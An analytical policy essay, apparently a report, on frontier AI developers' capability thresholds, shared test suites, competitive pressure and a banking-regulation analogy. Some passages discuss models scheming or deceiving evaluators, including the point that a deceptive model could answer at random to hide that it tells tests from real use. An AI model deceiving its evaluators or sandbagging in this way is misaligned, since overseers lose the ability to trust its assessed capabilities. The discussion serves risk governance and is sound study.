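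A few months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. In September it concluded that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold.

Other companies' policies would have treated Astra differently. Google has only one cyber level, so a model like Astra could not move from a lower set of requirements to a higher one. Google requires safeguards against cyber misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders. It expects the model's weights to be protected earlier, but it allows internal use and further development before the other safeguards are in place. OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well if a model reaches its "Critical"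 level. Under Anthropic's policy, Astra's hacking ability would not have crossed any threshold.

Yet Anthropic again took strong action without one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

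These two episodes show that a company can restrain itself without a written threshold, but they don't show that such restraint will last or spread to other companies. Amodei himself called for laws that would let regulators block releases.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

All three companies had thresholds for biology but reached different verdicts. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in 2025 although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice enough to meet that threshold. Anthropic provisionally applied the safeguards for its lower biological threshold to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model had crossed it. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below its critical level.

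Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. It is a natural candidate for a common suite, but a score alone can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds concern whether a person would succeed in making a weapon and, at Anthropic, in using it. The test involves no such person and no laboratory, and it doesn't cover chemical weapons or bacteria. Assessors have to judge how much good answers would help a novice who had never grown a virus, and two careful assessors could reach different conclusions from the same score.

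They could also agree on the answer and still choose different levels, because they place the burden of proof differently. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its standard safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise Anthropic had to apply the stronger set. Under a rule like this, a developer that is unsure applies the stronger safeguards. An equally unsure developer would keep the standard ones if its rule was to wait until tests showed that the model had crossed the threshold.

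Suppose two developers study the same test results and agree there is a 30% chance that a model could give a novice dangerous help. One applies strong safeguards unless the chance is below 5%, while the other applies them only if it is above 50%. The first will put the model in the higher risk category and the second won't.

Neither rule is simply a mistake. Each follows from a view about which error is worse. If $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, $M$ the cost of missing a dangerous model and $F$ the cost of a false alarm, then safeguards are worth applying when

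$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

A developer that thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should act when it sees a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, while one that thinks they are equally bad should act at 50%. For biological weapons, the first view seems much more plausible, since a miss could contribute to a pandemic and a false alarm mostly makes the model less helpful to some legitimate biologists. A hazard benchmark can't measure how bad either error would be, so developers have to decide this separately.

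Better tests help because they shrink the range in which the rule matters. If further study moved the estimate from 30% to 2%, or to 90%, the two developers would agree. But capabilities rise gradually, and a developer may have to decide while its model is still in the uncertain range. Anthropic faced this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that this precaution wouldn't depend on whether it judged that a model had crossed the threshold.

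The standard of proof can vary even within one framework. Google's biological levels require a finding that the model provides enough help to cause harm. Its tracked level for stealth is more cautious and applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control.

Companies and outside reviewers can see the same evidence and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and a large amount of unpublished data on automated AI research, which was far more information than any benchmark score could provide. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but doubted the company's verdict on its early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

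### What a common suite would settle

A common test suite would stop a developer from getting a lower risk level by testing less thoroughly. That would help, but most of the disagreements above would remain.

Common tests could show when the wording of the thresholds matters, though they wouldn't change it. If a suite of biological tests scored the steps of making a weapon separately from the steps of using it, everyone could see whether a model fell between OpenAI's threshold and Anthropic's, which a single overall score would hide.

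A suite that tests only the model doesn't measure uplift, so it can't settle the baseline. Researchers could add a trial in which some people attempt harmless stand-in tasks with the model and others attempt them without it. All developers would then have a common estimate of the model's effect under those conditions. They would still have to choose what the second group could use. That group would need the tools available in 2021 to match OpenAI's threshold, or the AI models available in 2023 to match Anthropic's higher one.

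A common test suite also wouldn't determine how much uncertainty developers should tolerate. It would reduce uncertainty by making results more precise, and its rules could require developers to publish the remaining uncertainty with each score. Outsiders could then see that two companies had interpreted the same result differently, but both companies could continue as before.

Each developer would have the common suite's results and would add its own evidence. OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as evaluations when it judged Astra in August. Google considers what it learns from monitoring its released models and from past incidents. Some of this evidence reaches one company first. In November 2025, as Jackson and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run a large espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A company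 that has just seen attackers use its model this way has good reason to be more worried by a middling benchmark score than a company that hasn't. Requiring both to assign the same risk level from the score alone would discard useful information.

Release plans also affect the decision, and here comparable scores could even work against safety. When Google decides which safeguards a model needs, it may consider how widely it will release the model and what its rivals have done. If another public model is similarly capable and has weak safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but the company's board and the trust that oversees it must both approve if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

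A developer that wants to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival's can't easily show that the rival's model is as capable as its own. A common test suite would provide that evidence. Suppose one developer releases a model that scores 40 with almost no safeguards. A second developer whose model also scores 40 could point to the first and cite the published results to justify weakening its own safeguards, and a third could then cite both. Stelling and colleagues worry that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall collectively in this way.

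## Whether agreeing on the trigger matters more than comparing scores

If each developer can justify weakening its safeguards by pointing to a rival's, only a trigger that none of them can change alone will stop safeguards from getting weaker. This is the main reason to care more about agreeing on triggers than about comparing scores. But a common threshold achieves little without a common test, and the easiest way to see why is to consider introducing them one at a time.

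Two invented developers, Ash and Birch, have models that would each score 40 out of 100 under thorough testing. Ash tests thoroughly and has promised to act at a score of 30. Birch gives its model little time and few tools, records a score of 25, and has promised to act at 50. The industry could adopt a common test, which would give both models a 40, or a common threshold of 35, or both.

| | Private thresholds | Common threshold of 35 |
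|---|---|---|
| Private tests | Ash acts. Birch reports 25 and doesn't act. Nobody outside can compare the two scores. | Ash acts. Birch reports 25, doesn't act, and claims to meet the common standard. |
| Common test | Both report 40. Ash acts and Birch doesn't, and everyone can see it. | Both report 40 and both act. |

Birch adds safeguards only if the industry adopts both a common test and a common threshold. If the industry adopts only the test, customers and governments can at least see that Birch is selling a model as capable as the one Ash has restricted. Birch looks as careful as Ash if there is only a common threshold, because it has signed the same rule and complied with it according to its own test.

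Developers can agree on a threshold and still avoid triggering it if each chooses its own test conditions. Suppose they agreed to add safeguards to any model that can finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, but each set its own token budget. A developer could choose a budget too small for even Mythos Preview to finish, report zero completions, and truthfully say it had applied the rule.

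Thresholds stated in words leave even more room for interpretation. Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can defend almost any release speed or access policy while claiming much the same safety commitments as its competitors.

So if the industry could have only one of the two, a common test would probably do more good than common wording. The argument for agreeing on the trigger still holds, because a trigger, unlike a threshold, specifies what evidence counts, so developers can't fully agree on one without also agreeing on how to measure the capability. It is still disputed whether developers who measure in the same way also need to agree on where to draw the line, which is much harder.

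### The argument from competition

The argument for taking that step has three premises.

1. Safeguards cost money, computing power and time, and the developer that applies them pays.
2. A developer with weaker safeguards gains ground on rivals with stronger ones.
3. A developer can move a threshold that it set for itself.

If all three are true, competition will tend to push private thresholds toward those of the least careful developer. A threshold that no company can change alone would stop this, but comparable scores by themselves won't, since they measure how capable the models are and leave each company free to decide what to do about it.

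There is good evidence that safeguards take time and computing power. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its model releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power to train models or serve customers.

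The evidence that rivals gain when one developer slows down is mostly testimony. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people, many of them staff at the leading laboratories, signed a letter arguing that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, according to a summary by The AI Daily Brief. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. People who have chosen not to slow down have an obvious reason to blame their competitors, and "prevents" is too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both later paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. But those pauses lasted weeks or months, and a short delay is easier to accept than a permanent disadvantage.

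The third premise is plainly true. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two of the company's thresholds since the previous report, those for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic didn't need any other developer's consent to make them. A company that learns more about a danger should improve its definition of it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change improves the definition or weakens it.

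The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* makes the stronger claim that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then loosened them as competition grew. METR found capability thresholds at nine of 12 companies, but not that all nine had later loosened them. The clearest case of loosening is Anthropic's, in February 2026.

### What developers have written about one another

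The leading developers have said in their own policies that their safeguards depend on what others do. Google DeepMind wrote that its framework would reduce risk for society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted by Anterola and colleagues). According to the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier version went further and reserved Google's right to make its adoption of the framework's measures depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

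OpenAI added a clause to its framework in April 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

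These conditions are less restrictive than they look. Suppose protection were scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI were at 8, and a rival released an equally capable model at 3. Attackers could already use the rival's model, so OpenAI might reasonably conclude that dropping to 4 would add little to the overall risk. It would still be more protective than the rival. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful developer's level of protection would in effect become the minimum for all the others, even though nobody had agreed to it.

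A similar provision in 2025 let Anthropic reconsider its required safeguards if another developer passed one of the capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic promised that in that case it would stay more conservative than the other developer and push for regulation.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with industry-wide recommendations and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company kept both in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

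According to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would take the lead, and the one that paused would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

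A pledge to pause only when significantly ahead is reasonable for a company with a large lead, which can pause without falling behind. But if two companies with the same pledge are about level, neither has to pause. The pledge therefore doesn't apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. A shared trigger would avoid this problem because each company's duty to act would depend on its own model, not on how far behind its rivals were.

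### When published scores are enough

A small example shows when scores would be enough without a shared trigger. Two companies, Ash and Birch, have equally capable models, and each chooses strict or lax safeguards. The invented numbers below combine each company's profits with the benefit it gets from a safer industry. Ash's result comes first in each pair.

| | Birch strict | Birch lax |
|---|---|---|
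| Ash strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ash lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch is strict, Ash gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If Birch is lax, Ash gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. So Ash does better with lax safeguards whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

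In this situation, Ash's private threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous Ash thinks its model is. The company may sincerely want everyone to act at 30 and still choose 50 for itself. Amodei's recent proposals contain a similar gap. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself plans to try waiting 14 days. A first trial might well be short for other reasons, but a company would also ask a law to require more than it was willing to do alone if it expected rivals to use the extra weeks against it.

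Now suppose that everyone publishes scores from a common test. Customers, recruits and journalists can see when a company has put weak safeguards on a dangerous model, and their reaction costs that company an amount $v$. Ash will prefer to be strict against a strict Birch if

$$3 > 4 - v,$$

and against a lax Birch if

$$0 > 1 - v.$$

Both conditions reduce to $v > 1$. If $v$ is 1.5, a company that is lax while its rival is strict gets only 2.5, so it does better to be strict. Published scores are then enough without an agreed trigger. If $v$ is 0.6, both companies remain lax and get 0.4 each instead of 1, so the publicity hurts them without making either model safer.

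Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives some reason to think that $v$ can be large. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

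Amodei is praising his own company's strategy, and he gives no example of a rival adopting an expensive safeguard because of it. The pressure should be strongest on companies that compete for the same few researchers. It may be much weaker on a developer in another country that releases its model weights for free. Amodei also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

### How a shared trigger raises the cost of being lax

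Before anyone punishes Birch for lax safeguards, they have to believe two things: that its model really has the dangerous ability, and that a model with this ability needs strict safeguards. Birch can dispute either. Let $c$ be the cost to Birch if outsiders are convinced of both, $a$ the chance that they accept that the model has the ability, and $b$ the chance that, having accepted this, they also agree it needs strict safeguards. On average, being lax then costs Birch

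$$v = c \times a \times b.$$

A common test raises $a$, because Birch can no longer claim that its score means something different from Ash's. A shared trigger raises $b$, because Birch can no longer say that it draws the line elsewhere. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.4, and each agreement would raise the one it affects to 0.9.

| Cost to Birch if outsiders are convinced | Neither agreement | One of the two | Both |
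|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The companies choose strict safeguards only where the result is above 1. When the cost to Birch is 3, either agreement is enough, and when it is 2, they need both. When it is 1, even both are too weak, and the companies would choose strict safeguards only if they faced some further penalty, such as a legal one.

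In practice, the more valuable agreement is whichever fills the bigger gap, even though the example gives the two equal power. For cyberattack, a shared trigger would add more than another common test. AISI already tests several developers' models on the same simulated network, so outsiders have a fair idea of which models are similarly capable, but they have no agreed view of what a developer should do at a given score. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts, yet their developers responded quite differently.

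In biology, though, developers would probably do better to improve the tests before agreeing on a score that should trigger action, because the tests are still a poor guide to uplift.

There is one more way in which scores could be enough. The example treats the choice as if companies made it once, but they release new models every few months and can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose Ash and Birch each stay strict until the other is lax, and are then lax for good. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a company cares about its results at each release compared with the one before. If Ash stays strict it gets 3 every time. If it turns lax it gets 4 once and 1 at every release after that. Staying strict is at least as good when

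$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad \delta \geq \frac{1}{3}.$$

A company that cares half as much about each release as about the one before has $\delta = 0.5$, so it would stay strict even if customers and journalists took no notice. But if Birch needed an extra release to notice what Ash had done, Ash would get 4 twice, and staying strict would require a $\delta$ of at least about 0.58, so the same company would turn lax. Comparable scores help because they let rivals notice sooner.

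This is the best argument for scores without a shared trigger, but it assumes that Ash and Birch agree on what "lax" means. If Ash thinks the danger begins at a score of 30 and Birch thinks it begins at 50, Birch may release a model at 40 in good faith and Ash may treat it as a betrayal. Both would then be lax permanently because of a misunderstanding. They could avoid this by agreeing on the trigger beforehand.

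### What happened when banks rated the same risks

Banking regulators have tried setting a shared threshold while letting some banks do their own measuring. Banks must hold capital, mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, where a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Regulators have let many large banks calculate these weights with their own models.

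The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, examined the results in two reports in 2013. For one report, banks applied their models to the same hypothetical trading portfolios. On a diversified portfolio, the highest capital requirement was more than twice the lowest.

The other paper, *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book*, compared how 32 large banks rated a common set of borrowers, mostly governments, banks and companies that rarely default. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. If a bank reported a capital ratio of 10%, replacing its risk weights with more typical ones could move the ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction. For 22 of the 32 banks, the change was less than 1 point.

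In December 2017 the Committee adopted a minimum called the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but they can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Suppose the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion. The bank has to use €72.5 billion, so its minimum capital at 8% rises from €4 billion to €5.8 billion. The Committee planned to phase in the full floor by 2027 but later postponed this to 2028.

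The banks had a common threshold and private tests, the arrangement in the upper right corner of the table about Ash and Birch, and could hold quite different amounts of protection against similar risks. They agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky those borrowers were. Similarly, AI developers could all accept that Mythos Preview is a better hacker than GPT-4o and still disagree about whether either is dangerous. The Committee's solution resembles the common floor that Anterola and colleagues want, since a bank may be more cautious than the floor requires but not less.

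The history supports a shared trigger only when it comes with a shared way of measuring. It is weaker evidence about whether publicity alone would have worked, because the Committee didn't name the banks in its results. Customers therefore couldn't punish a bank for a low estimate, and $v$ stayed close to zero.

The parallel is weaker in other ways. Regulators can compel a bank to raise capital, and they can eventually check many of its estimates against the loans that went bad. Nobody has a similar record of AI-assisted attacks to check estimates against. Capital is also one safeguard measured in one unit, so a regulator can ask for 10% more of it, but there is no obvious way to ask for 10% more monitoring and get the same thing from every developer.

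The banking exercise also differs from a common test suite in that the Committee gave many banks the same portfolio to see how far their judgments varied, while a common suite measures how far models' abilities vary. AI developers could copy the banking exercise more directly by giving their safety teams identical test results for an invented model and asking each team which risk level it would assign. This would cost little and reveal no company's secrets. It would also show how far apart the private thresholds are, which most affects whether a common threshold is worth the trouble.

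### Objections to a common threshold

One objection is that acceptable risk is a value judgment that no test can settle. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that decisions about acceptable risk ultimately need public debate and institutions that represent collective values. But this is at least as strong an argument against letting each company decide alone. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds because other people bear the risk. They doubt that industry bodies can be independent when leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

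A floor also needs less agreement than the objection assumes. Suppose three companies want the whole industry to act at scores of 20, 30 and 45. All three accept that a model scoring 45 needs safeguards, so they could agree to a floor at 45 without changing their views. The floor would change nothing at first, but it would stop any of them from later raising its threshold to 60. Setting the floor at 25 would still require persuading or overruling the second and third companies.

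A more practical worry is that early agreement could lock in a bad threshold. The tests are new, and some become outdated quickly, as The Last Ones did between April and August 2026. Anthropic once promised a sixfold safety margin that it later found it couldn't measure. If the whole industry had adopted that margin, companies would have had to negotiate a correction, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. Setting their own thresholds also lets companies learn from one another. Stelling and colleagues found that even the highest-scoring company could improve a good deal by borrowing from its rivals.

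The usual reply is to give the threshold an expiry date and a fixed review schedule. That would deal with tests that become too easy, but it doesn't help when nobody knows roughly where the threshold belongs. Anterola and colleagues accept this and decline to propose a numerical floor for biology because the evidence is too thin. If the floor is too lax, a worried developer can still act earlier, but a floor that is too strict burdens everyone until the next review. This favors starting with a fairly lax floor and tightening it as the tests improve, though with biological weapons a few years of laxity could do great harm.

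A minimum standard may also become the norm. Suppose Ash acts at 30 and Birch at 50, and the industry adopts a minimum standard of acting by 40. Birch has to tighten its threshold, but Ash may relax its own to 40 and tell critics that it meets the industry standard. The average threshold hasn't changed, but the public is better protected against misuse, because someone who wants help with an attack will go to the most permissive developer, which now acts at 40 instead of 50.

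For dangers that arise inside a company, such as the theft of model weights, there is no such compensation, so Ash's relaxation is a loss to weigh against Birch's improvement. Companies need a reason to stay above the minimum. Amodei's proposals include two, according to InfoCom. American states could set stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had met the federal requirements.

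Developers may also train or test their models so that they score just below the trigger. If a developer does this by removing a model's ability to attack networks, the trigger has worked as intended. The harm comes when the developer lowers the score without removing the ability, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the crash test hit.

A developer could cheat more easily by running the whole test several times and publishing only the lowest result. A model with a true 10% chance of finishing The Last Ones on each attempt will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. If its developer runs the ten-attempt test three times, there is about a 72% chance that at least one run will score zero.

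This is why Anterola and colleagues want the number of attempts, the token budget and the test harness fixed in advance. Outside testers and secret tasks would help too. Newman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a model just under the threshold is still some way from real danger. These measures don't make gaming impossible, but private thresholds are no better protected, since a developer that writes both the test and the pass mark can adjust either without anyone noticing.

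The last objection is that different release conditions justify different triggers. A model that only ten vetted security companies can use may be safe at a score that would be alarming in a model anyone can download. A single trigger for all releases would either burden the vetted service for little benefit or allow the release of dangerous open-weight models. Anterola and colleagues agree, arguing that a model can be unacceptable as open weights but potentially acceptable under strong enough access controls.

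Developers could meet this objection by agreeing on several triggers, one for each release condition. They might require stronger safeguards at a score of 20 for open weights, 35 for public access and 60 for vetted customers. The same three triggers would apply to every developer, so the agreement would still prevent a race to the bottom. But a company whose model scored 50 would have a strong incentive to avoid the safeguards by calling its customers vetted after checking little more than an email address, so developers would also have to agree on what counts as vetting.

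## Common thresholds defined in words

Each of those triggers would need a description of the ability it guards against, and several groups have tried to write descriptions that every developer could share. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adopts the UK government's standard that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has reached it. Most proposals so far would have difficulty meeting that standard.

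### The industry's biosafety threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) comes closest to an agreed definition. It compares the frameworks of six member companies and reports an emerging consensus on one core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

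The Forum calls the companies' own versions slight variations on this, but some of the differences matter. Amazon's version required a model to help someone produce *and* deploy a weapon, while the Forum's uses "or", so help with any one of its three activities is enough. Google's version at the time concerned a "low-resourced actor", which could include a trained virologist with no money.

To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, developers should ask whether it does five things significantly better than other available resources: generating or assessing ideas for a threat, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping to design a weapon, helping to release it, and carrying out biological research by itself. The Forum recommends that experts probe the model for the first of these. It suggests uplift studies for acquisition, troubleshooting and release, and benchmarks and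 laboratory tasks for independent research. It doesn't expect any single test to be enough, and it says that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would be. Testers have no rule for judging a model that does well on three of the tasks and badly on two.

Every company describes the help a model gives with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum accepts that developers must judge what the word means, which makes companies harder to compare. It also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring that help. But it treats the threshold mainly as a reason to assess a model further or add safeguards, partly because a novice with good instructions still needs a laboratory and materials. The vagueness therefore matters less, since a mistaken judgment may lead only to an extra study.

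### A standard list of smaller skills

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that companies replace their own capability levels with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. His example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. A tester would check for each skill on the list, and a model that lacked any of them could not yet scheme.

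Evaluators should find it easier to agree about narrow skills. But testing for necessary skills can only rule danger out, since a model that has several of them may still not be dangerous. The method also suits scheming better than weapons, because a scheming model has to do everything itself, whereas a person using a model to make a weapon may be able to supply the skill the model lacks.

The list in Pistillo's plan would not be a shared trigger, because each company would still identify which skills on it pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards. Two companies could adopt the same list and act at different points on it. Pistillo would also have companies promise not to develop or release a model further until they had made a "safety case" that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence, so someone would have to judge whether it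 was good enough.

Pistillo considers the objection that this would take too long. The International Organization for Standardization usually needs about three years to develop a standard, and companies might make more progress by agreeing on the meaning of "meaningfully improved assistance," a phrase from OpenAI's first framework. He replies that companies could start with the skills on which experts already agree, settle a first list through the Frontier Model Forum, and leave standards bodies to refine it. But some tests become outdated within months, so three years is still a long time.

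### Thresholds for each kind of risk

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including cyberattack, discrimination and job losses. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful than baseline sources, such as scientific papers and technical manuals, for finding information, planning an attack and carrying it out. They define "substantial" as more than detectable, which rules out trivial effects but leaves a wide range above them.

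Definitions of words like "significantly" often rely on another word of the same kind. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno calls a capability significantly dangerous if it lets more people cause the harm, or if it "substantially increases" the harm's speed, scale, reliability or concealment.

Raman and colleagues suggest illustrative numbers. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if, at any stage of an attack, it raised the attacker's estimated chance of success, or the accuracy or completeness of the attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. Testers who compare people with experts would instead draw the line halfway between an unaided non-expert and an expert, provided the gain was at least 10 points.

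A model can pass under one of these rules and fail under another. Suppose a non-expert's plan scores 20 out of 100 without the model and 42 with it, and an expert's plan scores 60. An evaluator using the 25-point rule would pass the model because the gain is only 22 points. An evaluator who compares the non-expert with the expert would set the threshold at 40 and fail the model.

Applying a threshold also requires a choice about how to treat sampling error. If a trial puts the gain at 18 points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 30, the average is below the 25-point threshold but the top of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues propose a larger trial in that case, which is sensible but doesn't settle what the developer may do in the meantime.

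Raman and colleagues also found a disagreement over the word "substantial". An earlier Anthropic document had used "substantial lowering of barriers" for a model that brings a non-expert up to the level of an expert, but Raman and colleagues use "substantial" for a model that gets the non-expert halfway to that level.

Evaluators can agree and still be wrong. Raman and colleagues propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. Because such deception is hard to detect, they suggest instead measuring whether the model can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But as they acknowledge, a deceptive model could answer at random and score 50%, so two evaluators could agree on the score and both miss the deception.

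### Tripwires and the hardest possible test

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tries to write each threshold so that it points to a test. A tripwire is a capability that would call for strong and possibly expensive safeguards. He proposes six, covering basic and advanced chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, the discovery of software flaws, persuasion, and AI research itself. He pairs each with ideas for a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

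The tripwire for basic weapons concerns a person with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. A model reaches it if it can advise this person as well as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that could be catastrophic. Nobody can test this directly, so the limit eval approximates it with an uplift trial on laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute. For cyber operations, people with the skills of a moderately resourced state's hackers would use the model to attack organizations that had agreed to it, then report how they got in.

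The most useful part of the proposal is a rule for interpreting the results. If a model fails an easier test that it would need to pass to do well on the limit eval, it probably lacks the capability. If it passes the limit eval, it may still lack the capability, because a controlled test differs from the real world, but evaluators have no practical test left to show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act. Two evaluators who disagree about how dangerous a model is could still agree that this rule requires action.

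Karnofsky's comparison with a human expert gives evaluators a way to measure "meaningful" help. Researchers could give some volunteers a human adviser, perhaps by text message, and see whether the model helps other volunteers as much. But Karnofsky sets no pass mark. If 3 out of 20 amateurs finish the task with the model's help, one evaluator might call that a substantial chance and another might not. Limit evals are also slow and expensive, so developers will want to rely on cheaper tests for as long as they can.

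### Two careful evaluators and one sentence

These thresholds typically use phrases such as "meaningful assistance to novices". Suppose two evaluators receive the results of the same trial, in which volunteers attempted a harmless laboratory task. Some had only a search engine, some also had an AI model from 2023, and some had the new model. One evaluator counts only people without a science degree as novices, while the other includes biology graduates. They might also disagree about which group is the baseline, and about whether "meaningful" help has to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points or triple it. The success rates below are invented.

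| Who counts as a novice | Baseline | Success rate, baseline to new model | Up by 10 points? | At least tripled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No science degree | Search engine | 2% to 10% | No | Yes |
| No science degree | 2023 AI model | 4% to 10% | No | No |
| Biology degree | Search engine | 10% to 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Biology degree | 2023 AI model | 18% to 30% | Yes | No |

The sentence has eight reasonable readings here, and the model reaches the threshold under four of them. The two evaluators agree on every measurement and neither made a mistake, so the sentence fails the test that Raman and colleagues set.

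Real trials leave even more to judgment, as Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 shows. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's threshold at the time covered attackers with funding and up to a year to spend, so someone had to judge whether the results of the short planning exercise would hold for a much longer, funded attempt.

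Anthropic did set a numerical threshold for this trial, a fivefold improvement over the control group. *AI and Biological Risk* reports an objection from the research group Epoch AI that the control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. Either the scale went beyond 100% or no model could have reached the threshold. It was also unclear where the fivefold figure came from. Under Raman and colleagues' 25-point rule, a score of 50% would have been enough.

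The Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trials for the other six developers it reviewed, although Raman and colleagues describe earlier ones by OpenAI and Meta. Reviewers don't seem to agree even on what counts as such a trial.

### Anthropic's verdicts on its own threshold

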